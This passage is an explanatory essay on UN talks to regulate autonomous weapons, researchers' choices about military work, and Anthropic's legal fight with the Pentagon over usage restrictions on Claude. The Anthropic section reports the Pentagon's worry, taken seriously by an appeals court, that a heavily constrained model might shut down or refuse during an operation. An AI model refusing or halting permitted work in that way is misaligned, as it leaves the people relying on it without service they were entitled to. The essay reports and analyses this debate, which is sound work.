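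In November 2026, Russia, China and the United States were discussing a joint commitment to restrict AI in their nuclear arsenals, according to a South China Morning Post report cited in The Moscow Times' *Russia, China and U.S. in Talks to Curb AI Use in Nuclear* (2026). They do not appear to have announced a commitment by early December.

TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that, after the two leaders met in Shenzhen that month, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in "any military decisions". This sounds much broader than the 2024 statement but is also vaguer. Being involved could mean approving each attack or merely watching a screen, and neither government has explained which it meant or how anyone would check.

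## What have governments agreed so far?

Most of what governments have agreed on autonomous weapons is about as vague as a promise that humans will always be involved in military decisions. They have discussed the subject at the United Nations since 2014, and in 2026 they reached two agreements there that were more detailed. In September, an expert group agreed on a list of elements that future rules could contain. In November, governments gave the group two years to draw up an "instrument", but left open whether it would be legally binding.

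### How the convention works

Both agreements fall under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The convention contains mostly general rules, while five separate protocols limit particular weapons. Members choose which protocols to join. The 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal, including one for a new protocol. The last weapons they banned were blinding lasers, in 1995.

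The parties decided in 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons. They held three meetings of experts between 2014 and 2016 and then set up a formal Group of Governmental Experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Despite its name, the group is open to every party. In 2019 it agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, that people remain responsible for using them, and that new measures shouldn't hold back peaceful technology. The United States helped draft the principles and has cited them since, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. The United States gave up little by supporting them, because they aren't binding and mostly restate duties that governments already had.

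In 2023 the parties asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording let supporters and opponents of a treaty work on the same text. In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, and the president of the ICRC called for a treaty by 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AWS Guide for Diplomats* (2024). By March 2026 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had said governments would realistically miss the deadline, ThePrint reported.

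After 30 days of formal meetings over three years, the group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Human Rights Watch says the meeting ended early on 5 September. The dates differ because In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock", a diplomatic practice that keeps a meeting officially on its last day after midnight.

### What the September elements contain

The group agreed for the first time on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. Its draft *Rolling text* (December 2025) describes a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. According to an automatic United Nations transcript, In den Bosch explained on the last day that the definition in the final version depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. On that reading, Anduril's Altius would presumably count even if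 its operators always made the final decision.

In den Bosch also clarified that the phrase "specific group of targets" covers only targets that people have picked out themselves, as in the US directive. Like the directive, this reading does not settle the case of a formation that scatters before the drones arrive. The definition is also provisional, so governments can reopen it.

The rules that go with this definition became weaker in the last days of the talks. The table compares a draft from July, described in the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), with the final report, described in Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). Several delegates and In den Bosch also described the final report at a meeting the following week, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of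 the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript.

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final report |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibitions | No use of a weapon whose effects people can't anticipate and limit as the laws of war require | Restrictions on weapons that can't comply with the laws of war |
| Human role | Judgement and control, with four practical measures | Judgement and control, with less practical guidance, according to Panama |
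| Understanding the weapon | It must be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable | People must be able to understand its use and expected effects |
| Design and development | Mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Legal scope | All international law | The laws of war only |
| Ethics | Mentioned | Not mentioned |

Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch blames the changes on states including Russia and the United States.

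The loss of "explainable" and "traceable" would matter after a wrongful attack, when investigators need to know why the software selected its target. The loss of "design and development" matters more for research because, although some of the remaining measures apply at various stages of a weapon's life, the final text gives engineers little guidance on what not to build.

The text requires human involvement, but governments dispute the wording. Israel, Russia and the United States opposed the draft's phrase "context-appropriate human judgment and control", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. The Americans argued that the law contains no such requirement and that combining judgment and control leaves more room for different readings. American and Turkish diplomats now refer to "control and human judgment", which, read literally, requires only the judgment to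 be human.

Before the final session, the ICRC asked for two additions. The first was a ban on autonomous weapons that are triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents people. This would have ruled out the munition that killed surrendering soldiers in the earlier example. The second would limit the remaining weapons to targets that are military by nature, which would exclude civilian vehicles that only sometimes carry soldiers. Earlier drafts had included this limit, and the ICRC regretted its removal. Neither addition appears to be in the final report.

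Governments could accept the elements partly because they create no new obligations. Türkiye, where STM makes the Kargu-2, stated for the record that even the word "must" in the text refers only to duties each state already has. It also said the text doesn't require "constant direct human control" or the sharing of source code and training data.

### Who wants a treaty

Counts of the states that support a treaty vary because they measure different things. According to the ICRC, 163 states voted in the General Assembly's First Committee, the disarmament committee, in October 2026 for a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 states that want a legally binding instrument. At the November conference, about 100 states backed binding rules on a short timetable, according to Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate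 ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026). Human Rights Watch counted 76 that were ready to start negotiating, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties. A year earlier, Stop Killer Robots (2025) had reported a joint statement by 42 states.

A vote for a resolution is weak evidence that a government wants a treaty. General Assembly resolutions on disarmament don't bind anyone, and an "instrument" can be voluntary. The first resolution on autonomous weapons passed in 2023 by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, and the United States voted for it while continuing to oppose a treaty. The growth from 42 to 76 is probably the better sign of political movement.

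Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. The ICRC would prohibit those that are unpredictable and those that target people. Austria wants common rules because it fears a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that would weaken existing law. It also argued that further discussions not aimed at a treaty wouldn't settle the remaining questions. Panama's delegate doubted that such discussions were worth the money and suggested cutting them to five days a year.

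SIPRI's *Towards multilateral policy on AWS* (2025) finds that governments differ on more than whether they want a treaty. Switzerland, for example, wants binding rules but would accept a mix of binding and voluntary ones. France would like negotiations but offered to accept whatever mandate could win consensus.

### Why the United States, Russia and Israel resist

*US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) quotes a working paper of 4 November in which the United States proposed five more years of expert work on a non-binding instrument. American officials argued that the laws of war already cover these weapons and that governments can adopt and update voluntary rules faster than a treaty. They also argued that a treaty would create separate rules for the countries that ratified it, that nobody has shown autonomous weapons to be inherently indiscriminate, and that autonomy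 can "reduce the risks to civilians".

The argument about speed doesn't fit the proposed timetables. The United States wanted five years to write optional guidelines, while some supporters of a treaty wanted to negotiate one in a year. American officials had already proposed a non-binding code of conduct in December 2021, according to AFP's *US proposes 'code of conduct' at UN for killer robots* (2021). The argument about separate rules would apply to any treaty, because treaties bind only the countries that join them, and the United States has joined many that others have refused.

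The claim that autonomous weapons aren't inherently indiscriminate is a good reason not to ban all of them. It is a weaker objection to a two-tier treaty, which could allow a ship's missile defences and prohibit only weapons whose effects their users can't predict. The claim about protecting civilians needs a fair comparison between people and machines, and nobody appears to have published one.

Russia's delegate said in September that his government saw no "convincing arguments" for new restrictions and that autonomous weapons have big advantages, including for compliance with the laws of war. Russia accepts that people must control the weapons but wants each state to decide how. A rule that allowed this would hardly limit anyone, since a government could count almost any arrangement as control.

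Israel has also resisted binding rules and, like the United States and Russia, has an interest in keeping the autonomous or highly automated weapons it already has. Türkiye said the group's work should not even serve as a step towards a treaty.

### China and India

In a short statement in September, China's delegate supported "continuous development of rules" within the convention and hoped for a "mutually acceptable mandate". This commits China to very little, though it differs from Russia's claim that no new restrictions are needed. An earlier Chinese proposal would have banned only weapons with a set of extreme features, including being impossible to switch off once started. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

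India called the agreed elements a "strong and carefully balanced foundation" but asked for enough time to keep deliberating. It doesn't want rules to impede legitimate research or stigmatise new technologies, and it opposes parallel talks elsewhere. Its delegate added that countries live in "different security realities". India has nuclear-armed neighbours on two sides, so it has more reason than Austria to worry about giving up a weapon a rival might keep.

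### The November conference

The CCW's Review Conference, which meets every five years, opened in Geneva on 16 November, and Russia immediately objected to the agenda. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) describes a dispute over the rights of observers. In *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026), Tariq Rauf, a former head of verification policy at the IAEA, says the dispute was about the European Union's right to speak. The conference never formally adopted its agenda or rules and worked informally all week, so it couldn't review how well governments were carrying out the convention's existing rules.

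Supporters of a treaty then weakened their own proposal repeatedly to win over Russia and the United States. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, gives the sequence:

1. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen states preferred a one-year deadline.
2. By Friday afternoon, the proposal was for a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
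3. During the night, this became an instrument with binding and non-binding elements.
4. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
5. By 3:30 a.m., "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Russia's head of delegation reportedly said he had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The conference president, Swiss ambassador Julien Thöni, confirmed that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

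The agreed mandate gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. The group will also recommend the instrument's legal form, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Thöni said the work would clarify which weapons the laws of war allow governments to prohibit and which they can only regulate.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the agreement a "significant achievement", although Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. She said a binding instrument was "still open", according to Anews. One campaigner told Alabama Public Radio the deal was a "nothing burger". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules, and urged governments to find a way to act on the vote of the 163 states.

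The change from "negotiate" to "elaborate" probably matters less than the hours spent on it suggest. In 2019 Russia itself sponsored the General Assembly resolution that set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and governments adopted that convention five years later. But the committee knew it was writing a convention and could vote if consensus failed. The expert group on autonomous weapons doesn't know whether its instrument will be binding or what it must prohibit, and a single state can block the result.

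Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they wanted. This is truer of Russia than of the United States, which had asked for five years and a non-binding outcome. The mandate gives two years and leaves open whether the outcome will be binding. But both countries can still veto a protocol in 2028, so the shorter timetable mainly means they would have to do so sooner.

### Voluntary declarations

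Governments have made some commitments outside the CCW that are easier to accept because nobody can enforce them. In February 2023 the United States launched its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy (*The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use*, 2023). More than 50 countries have endorsed it, agreeing among other things to review the legality of military AI, test it, train its users and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways.

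The declaration applies to military AI in general, so it also covers decision-support systems like those used in Gaza, which the CCW talks leave out. SIPRI thinks governments may be missing an opportunity by keeping the two discussions apart. But the declaration is not legally binding, and neither Russia nor China has endorsed it.

The Netherlands and South Korea also started a series of summits on the responsible use of AI in the military. China supported the call to action from the 2023 summit in The Hague but not the document from the 2024 summit in Seoul. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, about 35 of the 85 countries present backed the final declaration, but the United States and China did not. These statements are voluntary, so the two governments' objections must go beyond legal enforcement.

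### A treaty without the main producers

Governments that want a treaty can negotiate one without waiting for consensus, as some did with landmines. In May 1996, after long talks, the CCW's members tightened their rules on landmines but didn't ban anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited governments that wanted a ban to negotiate a separate treaty, which they finished within a year. The United States never joined, but over time it stopped deploying anti-personnel mines and reduced its stockpile, according to WGCU. The treaty's influence had limits, though, and the United States sent anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024.

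Many governments, including Russia, India, Japan, South Korea and Britain, prefer to keep the work inside the CCW for now. Opponents of a treaty have an obvious interest in staying there, because they can veto any agreement. South Africa's view deserves more weight, because it wants a negotiating mandate but still warned that talks in several places would deepen divisions. Rauf expects a separate process only if the work in 2027 and 2028 produces nothing useful.

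Panama has suggested looking at Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties call a conference on a new protocol. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate in September are enough to call one. But other members would presumably insist that the conference also decide by consensus, so it might repeat the November meeting.

Governments could also take a treaty to the General Assembly, which can adopt one by vote. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates international sales of conventional weapons. Within days, its supporters took the text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by a large majority. Russia and India have not joined, and the United States signed the treaty but never ratified it. China joined in 2020, so a large arms producer may accept a treaty years after others have written it.

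If supporters negotiated a treaty without the producers, they could restore everything that was dropped from the September report. They could ban weapons that target people, cover design and development, and require weapons to be predictable. But the United States, Russia, Israel, Türkiye and probably China and India would stay outside the treaty, and those countries make most of the autonomous weapons now in service or close to it. Poland and the Baltic states, which have just left the landmine treaty because of Russia, would be unlikely to join. Ukraine would probably refuse too, at least during the war.

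Such a treaty would therefore do little for a soldier facing a Russian drone, but it would do more to limit the supply of banned weapons. Members could prohibit their companies from selling target-recognition software or specialised parts to any country for use in those weapons, and could stop funding research on them. Before the conference, at least 50 countries called for a strict timetable for binding rules. They included Germany, Italy, France and Brazil, which have arms companies and strong universities. If these four joined, their engineers would face legal limits on what they could build, while engineers in the United States or China would still have to set limits of their own.

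## Should researchers and companies take part or refuse?

Researchers began arguing about limits on their own work as soon as the 2015 open letter appeared. Two days later, Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the campaign for a ban, called the letter misguided and "perhaps even reckless" in *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015). He argued that no robot kills without people, since engineers build it and a commander decides to use it. He added that navies had for years used automatic guns in places where the risk to civilians was "virtually nil". He thought many signatories were really afraid of thinking machines, which he believed would never exist. He wanted the weapons, which he saw as highly automated systems, to be better regulated rather than banned.

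Toby Walsh, who helped publish the letter, replied in The Conversation that robots can kill without human intervention. His example was a Samsung sentry gun on the border between the two Koreas. In automatic mode, he wrote, it kills people up to four kilometres away unless they clearly raise their hands. Both men could be right about this gun, because by "intervention" Galliott meant that people build and deploy the weapon, while Walsh meant that someone approves the shot.

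Walsh's main complaint was that Galliott never said how the arms race would end if researchers welcomed the weapons. That complaint is fair, but people who refuse to work on the weapons face a similar one. If the most worried researchers stay away and armies get the weapons regardless, less worried people will have designed them.

Sean Welsh, who writes about robot ethics, had already used a version of this point as a reason to take part. In The Conversation's *AI researchers should not retreat from battlefield robots* (2015), he complained that the letter in effect told researchers to keep their hands clean. If military work tarnishes a field, he wrote, AI was "born tarnished", because Alan Turing worked on wartime codebreaking. He listed problems he thought researchers were well placed to study, such as whether a robot can tell a civilian from a soldier or weigh civilian deaths against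 a military gain. He wanted them to either solve these problems or prove them unsolvable, so that governments could base policy on experiments.

Welsh's programme would produce useful knowledge, but it addresses only some of the worries he lists. Another is that robots make war easier to start, and better engineering could make that problem worse. The history he cites doesn't settle much either, since researchers in a field with military origins can still refuse a particular kind of military work.

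### The pledge, the boycott and Project Maven

In July 2018 the Future of Life Institute published a pledge whose signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. About 2,400 individuals and 160 organisations had signed by its launch, including Google DeepMind and its founders. The pledge has no inspectors or penalties, and it doesn't appear to have stopped any weapons programme. Its signatories can still publish recognition methods that weapons engineers can use.

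A boycott earlier that year had a more visible result. KAIST, a leading South Korean university, had opened a centre for military AI with the arms manufacturer Hanwha Systems. In April, Walsh and more than 50 other researchers from about 30 countries announced that they would not visit KAIST, host its staff or work with it until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. The president, Sung-Chul Shin, promised this almost at once, and the boycott ended within days.

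The researchers had leverage because KAIST wanted foreign partners and could meet their demand without giving up much. Shin said the university had never intended to build such weapons, so the boycott may not have prevented any. The centre's plans included object recognition and navigation for large undersea vehicles, and the assurance didn't clearly rule out either. But the assurance gave outsiders a public promise to hold the university to.

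In 2018, Google employees tried to end their company's contract to help the Pentagon's Project Maven detect objects in drone video. About 4,000 signed a letter of protest, and around a dozen resigned. In June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons and other technologies whose main purpose is to injure people.

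Project Maven continued after Google withdrew, with Palantir taking over much of the work. Planners used Palantir's software before the Minab school strike. Google's withdrawal kept its own engineers out of the project, but the Pentagon still got the software.

Google removed its principle on weapons in February 2025, less than seven years after adopting it, along with a commitment on surveillance. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that democracies should lead AI development and that companies and governments should work together to support national security. Hassabis had signed the 2018 pledge. Removing the principle doesn't strictly conflict with the pledge, which covers only lethal autonomous weapons, because the principle covered weapons in general. Still, the episode shows that managers can withdraw a voluntary commitment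 when the market or the government changes.

### Anthropic's two restrictions

Anthropic tried to take part while keeping limits on how its models were used. US defence and intelligence agencies had used its Claude models since 2024, according to *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the limits.

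In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, he argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

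The Pentagon argued that an elected government, acting within the law, decides how its armed forces fight. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted is illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. If that was true, the two sides disagreed less about how to use Claude than about who could rule out particular uses.

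Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said he had many other suppliers, none of which would ever hold a veto over the Pentagon. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, later gave an example of what such a veto might mean. He said Anthropic's leaders had told officials in December that the officials would have to call the company in real time to request an exception. An army can't plan an operation around such a call. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond its usage policy.

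Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic accepted the Pentagon's authority over military decisions but "cannot in good conscience" provide the access the Pentagon wanted. He had also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

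On the day of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and accused the company of trying to dictate how the military fights. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. He formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here".

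### Two laws and two rulings

Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on 27 August, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon on 25 September by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains that much of the difference between the rulings comes from the wording of the two laws.

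| Question | California, 27 August | Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct does the law cover? | An "adversary" who might sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who might sabotage or manipulate a product |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the government punish Anthropic for its opinions? | Yes | No, it acted because of a contract dispute |
| Should Anthropic have had a chance to respond first? | Yes | No, because the Pentagon needed to act quickly |
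| Does the designation stand? | No | Yes |

Lin found that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers but had broken the law by trying to make a public example of a critic. She thought the government's behaviour undermined its case, because it had threatened to treat Claude as essential and had kept negotiating after calling Anthropic a threat. The government later discussed using the company's new model, Mythos, in sensitive work. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban.

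In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic's training of Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating the product. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that the company had "noble intentions", but held that the law concerns "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to the Associated Press's *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They took seriously Hegseth's warning that a model with too many constraints might shut down during an operation and cause the operation to fail.

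Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" in light of nearby words such as "sabotage" and concluded that it covers only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith.

The judges also considered what a supplier can do to a model after delivering it. In California, unrebutted evidence showed that Anthropic can't change or switch off a Claude model once it is running on Pentagon systems. To alter its behaviour, the company would have to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers would test before using. The government dropped its claim to the contrary, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The Washington majority relied instead on Anthropic's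 control over training and its theoretical ability to supply updates, which is a real form of influence but one that every company that trains a model has.

Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets. The Washington ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but it doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products.

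On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no legal question broad enough to need the full court (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to rehear the case.

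### Should a supplier have a say?

The Pentagon's democratic argument has some force. Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If several companies set their own limits, officers would have to remember which software they may use for what. A company could also use this freedom for worse purposes, such as refusing to support an allied country where it has a commercial rival.

But a government's authority over its army doesn't normally include a right to buy whatever it wants on its own terms. If a company declines a contract, the government can still write different software or find another seller. "Lawful" is also a weak limit, because no American law specifically bans autonomous weapons. When Parnell said the Pentagon didn't want weapons without human involvement, he was describing a policy that his department could change without asking Congress.

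Anthropic's reliability argument resembles a manufacturer's warning that a ladder can't hold more than 150 kg, except that a warning lets the buyer decide whether to take the risk, and Anthropic's terms did not. If reliability had been the only issue, the company could have given the Pentagon its test results and left the decision to the Pentagon. The reliability argument will weaken if the models improve, but Anthropic also told the court that giving up the limits would contradict its "deeply held values", and that reason would still apply to a model that worked perfectly.

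The restriction was also narrower than much of the coverage suggests. Claude is too large to run on a small drone, so it would more likely plan or coordinate attacks from a data centre. And a ban on lethal autonomous warfare doesn't obviously cover software that recommends targets for an officer to approve, so a contract meant to prevent 20-second approvals would need different terms.

Refusing did not ruin Anthropic, but the company says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. When the appeals court declined in April to suspend the ban, it described the harm as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". On 19 November, Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq after raising $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised this way, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). A start-up that sells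 only to armies could not have afforded to refuse.

### If someone else will do the work

The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude. In July 2025 it had awarded agreements worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI announced a new deal just as the Pentagon was cutting ties with Anthropic. That deal reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. He was criticising a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

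Whether somebody else will do the work if researchers refuse depends partly on how many others can. Suppose a project needs 20 specialists. If 1,000 people could do the job and 900 of them refuse, the project still has five candidates for each post. If only 30 could do it and 11 refuse, it can't fill its posts. Recognising vehicles in drone video was already closer to the first case in 2018, which helps to explain why Maven survived. Work that needs rare skills or secret data may be closer to the second.

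A replacement may also take longer or perform differently. A six-month delay makes little difference to a weapon that armies will use for 30 years, unless something important happens in the meantime, such as an agreement on new rules. The quality of the replacement can matter more. Refusal makes things worse for people near the targets if the second-choice model misidentifies twice as many and the army uses it anyway, but protects them if the army waits because that model isn't good enough. Outsiders would need the Pentagon's test results to know which happened.

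Refusal can also change who works on a project. If careful engineers leave and indifferent ones stay, nobody may insist on another month of tests. This is the best argument for Welsh's side, but it assumes that careful engineers have some influence, such as the power to delay a release. If their objections are ignored, their presence mostly helps the project's reputation, so they should find out how much influence they would have before accepting the job.

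The philosopher Bernard Williams described the dilemma in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family, can take a job in a laboratory that works on chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research more eagerly. A person who counts only consequences should apparently tell George to take the job. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out George's integrity, because his deepest commitments become just one more item in the calculation.

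Williams's example shows that "someone else will do it" doesn't by itself make it right to take part. Most people wouldn't accept that excuse from a getaway driver. But the example doesn't show that George's refusal helps anyone else, which should matter to researchers who refuse for the sake of future victims. Researchers can reasonably refuse as a matter of conscience while admitting that the weapon will probably exist anyway.

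The argument also changes when many people face the same decision. If each of 30 specialists takes part because the other 29 would, the project goes ahead even if all 30 would rather it didn't. They could solve this by each promising to refuse once, say, 20 of them had made the same promise, so that nobody would give up a job until the group was large enough to stop the project. The 2018 pledge asks people to refuse regardless of what others do, which is simpler but gives a hesitant researcher less reason to sign. Companies that agreed with each other not to sell to a government might break competition law.

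People inside rival companies can still support a refusal. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief in Anthropic's favour in the Washington case. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also did so at an early stage. These briefs haven't changed the outcome so far, and the Pentagon still requires its AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". If Congress limited autonomous weapons by law, the Pentagon could not avoid the limit by changing suppliers. As the biologists who lobbied against germ weapons in the 1960s understood, a refusal that persuades lawmakers to act would achieve much more than one that only moves a contract to another company.

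### Work that people on both sides defend

The 2015 letter did not oppose all military research. It said AI could make battlefields safer for people, especially civilians, without creating new tools for killing. Welsh (2017), in *Three ways robots can save lives in war*, gives the example of bomb-disposal robots, which are mostly remotely operated and have little autonomy. Mine-clearing robots are similar, and if one sets off a mine, the explosion damages a machine instead of injuring a person.

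Even this work has military uses, since an army can use mine-clearing robots to open a path for an attack. But an attacking army needs one safe lane quickly, while a farmer needs nearly every mine in a field cleared. A researcher working on the farmer's problem will therefore spend more time on the last few mines and less on speed. Better detection of buried explosives also does little to help a drone find people, although better navigation over rough ground might help an armed robot reach them.

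Both sides may also be able to defend failure analysis. Work like the Patriot investigation can help an army repair a weapon and help a diplomat explain why the weapon needs tighter limits. Both sides can also defend research on verification, such as the sealed attack records described earlier.

Testing is harder to classify, because showing that a weapon rarely makes mistakes takes a lot of work. Suppose an army wants to be 95% confident that its software attacks a protected person in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of no mistakes in 3,000 independent trials would be 0.999^3000, or about 5%, so the army needs roughly 3,000 trials without a mistake. At ten realistic trials a day, this takes 300 days, and the result applies only to conditions like those in the trials.

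A researcher who builds a good simulator might let the army run a weapon's trials overnight. The army could then find dangerous faults it would otherwise have missed, but it could also approve the weapon almost a year sooner. Better tests may also give commanders the confidence to use weapons they would otherwise have left in storage. Opponents of autonomous weapons therefore have a reason to distrust safety research.

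The objection is weaker where armies already field weapons without adequate tests, because the alternative to a tested weapon is then an untested one. It is stronger where a weapon is kept out of service because no convincing test exists, which may be true of weapons that search for individual people. A test of whether such a weapon recognises surrender could show that nobody should field it, or it could give engineers a score to improve until the weapon passes.

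The terms of the work can affect whether testing a weapon speeds up its deployment or prevents it. Before agreeing to test one, a researcher can ask who will see the failures, whether outsiders may repeat the trials, and whether a bad result can stop the programme. An army may have good reasons to keep some results secret, since an enemy could exploit a published weakness, but it could show them to an independent body with the power to reject the weapon. If only the manager who wants the weapon approved sees the results, the research is more likely to speed up deployment than to prevent it.
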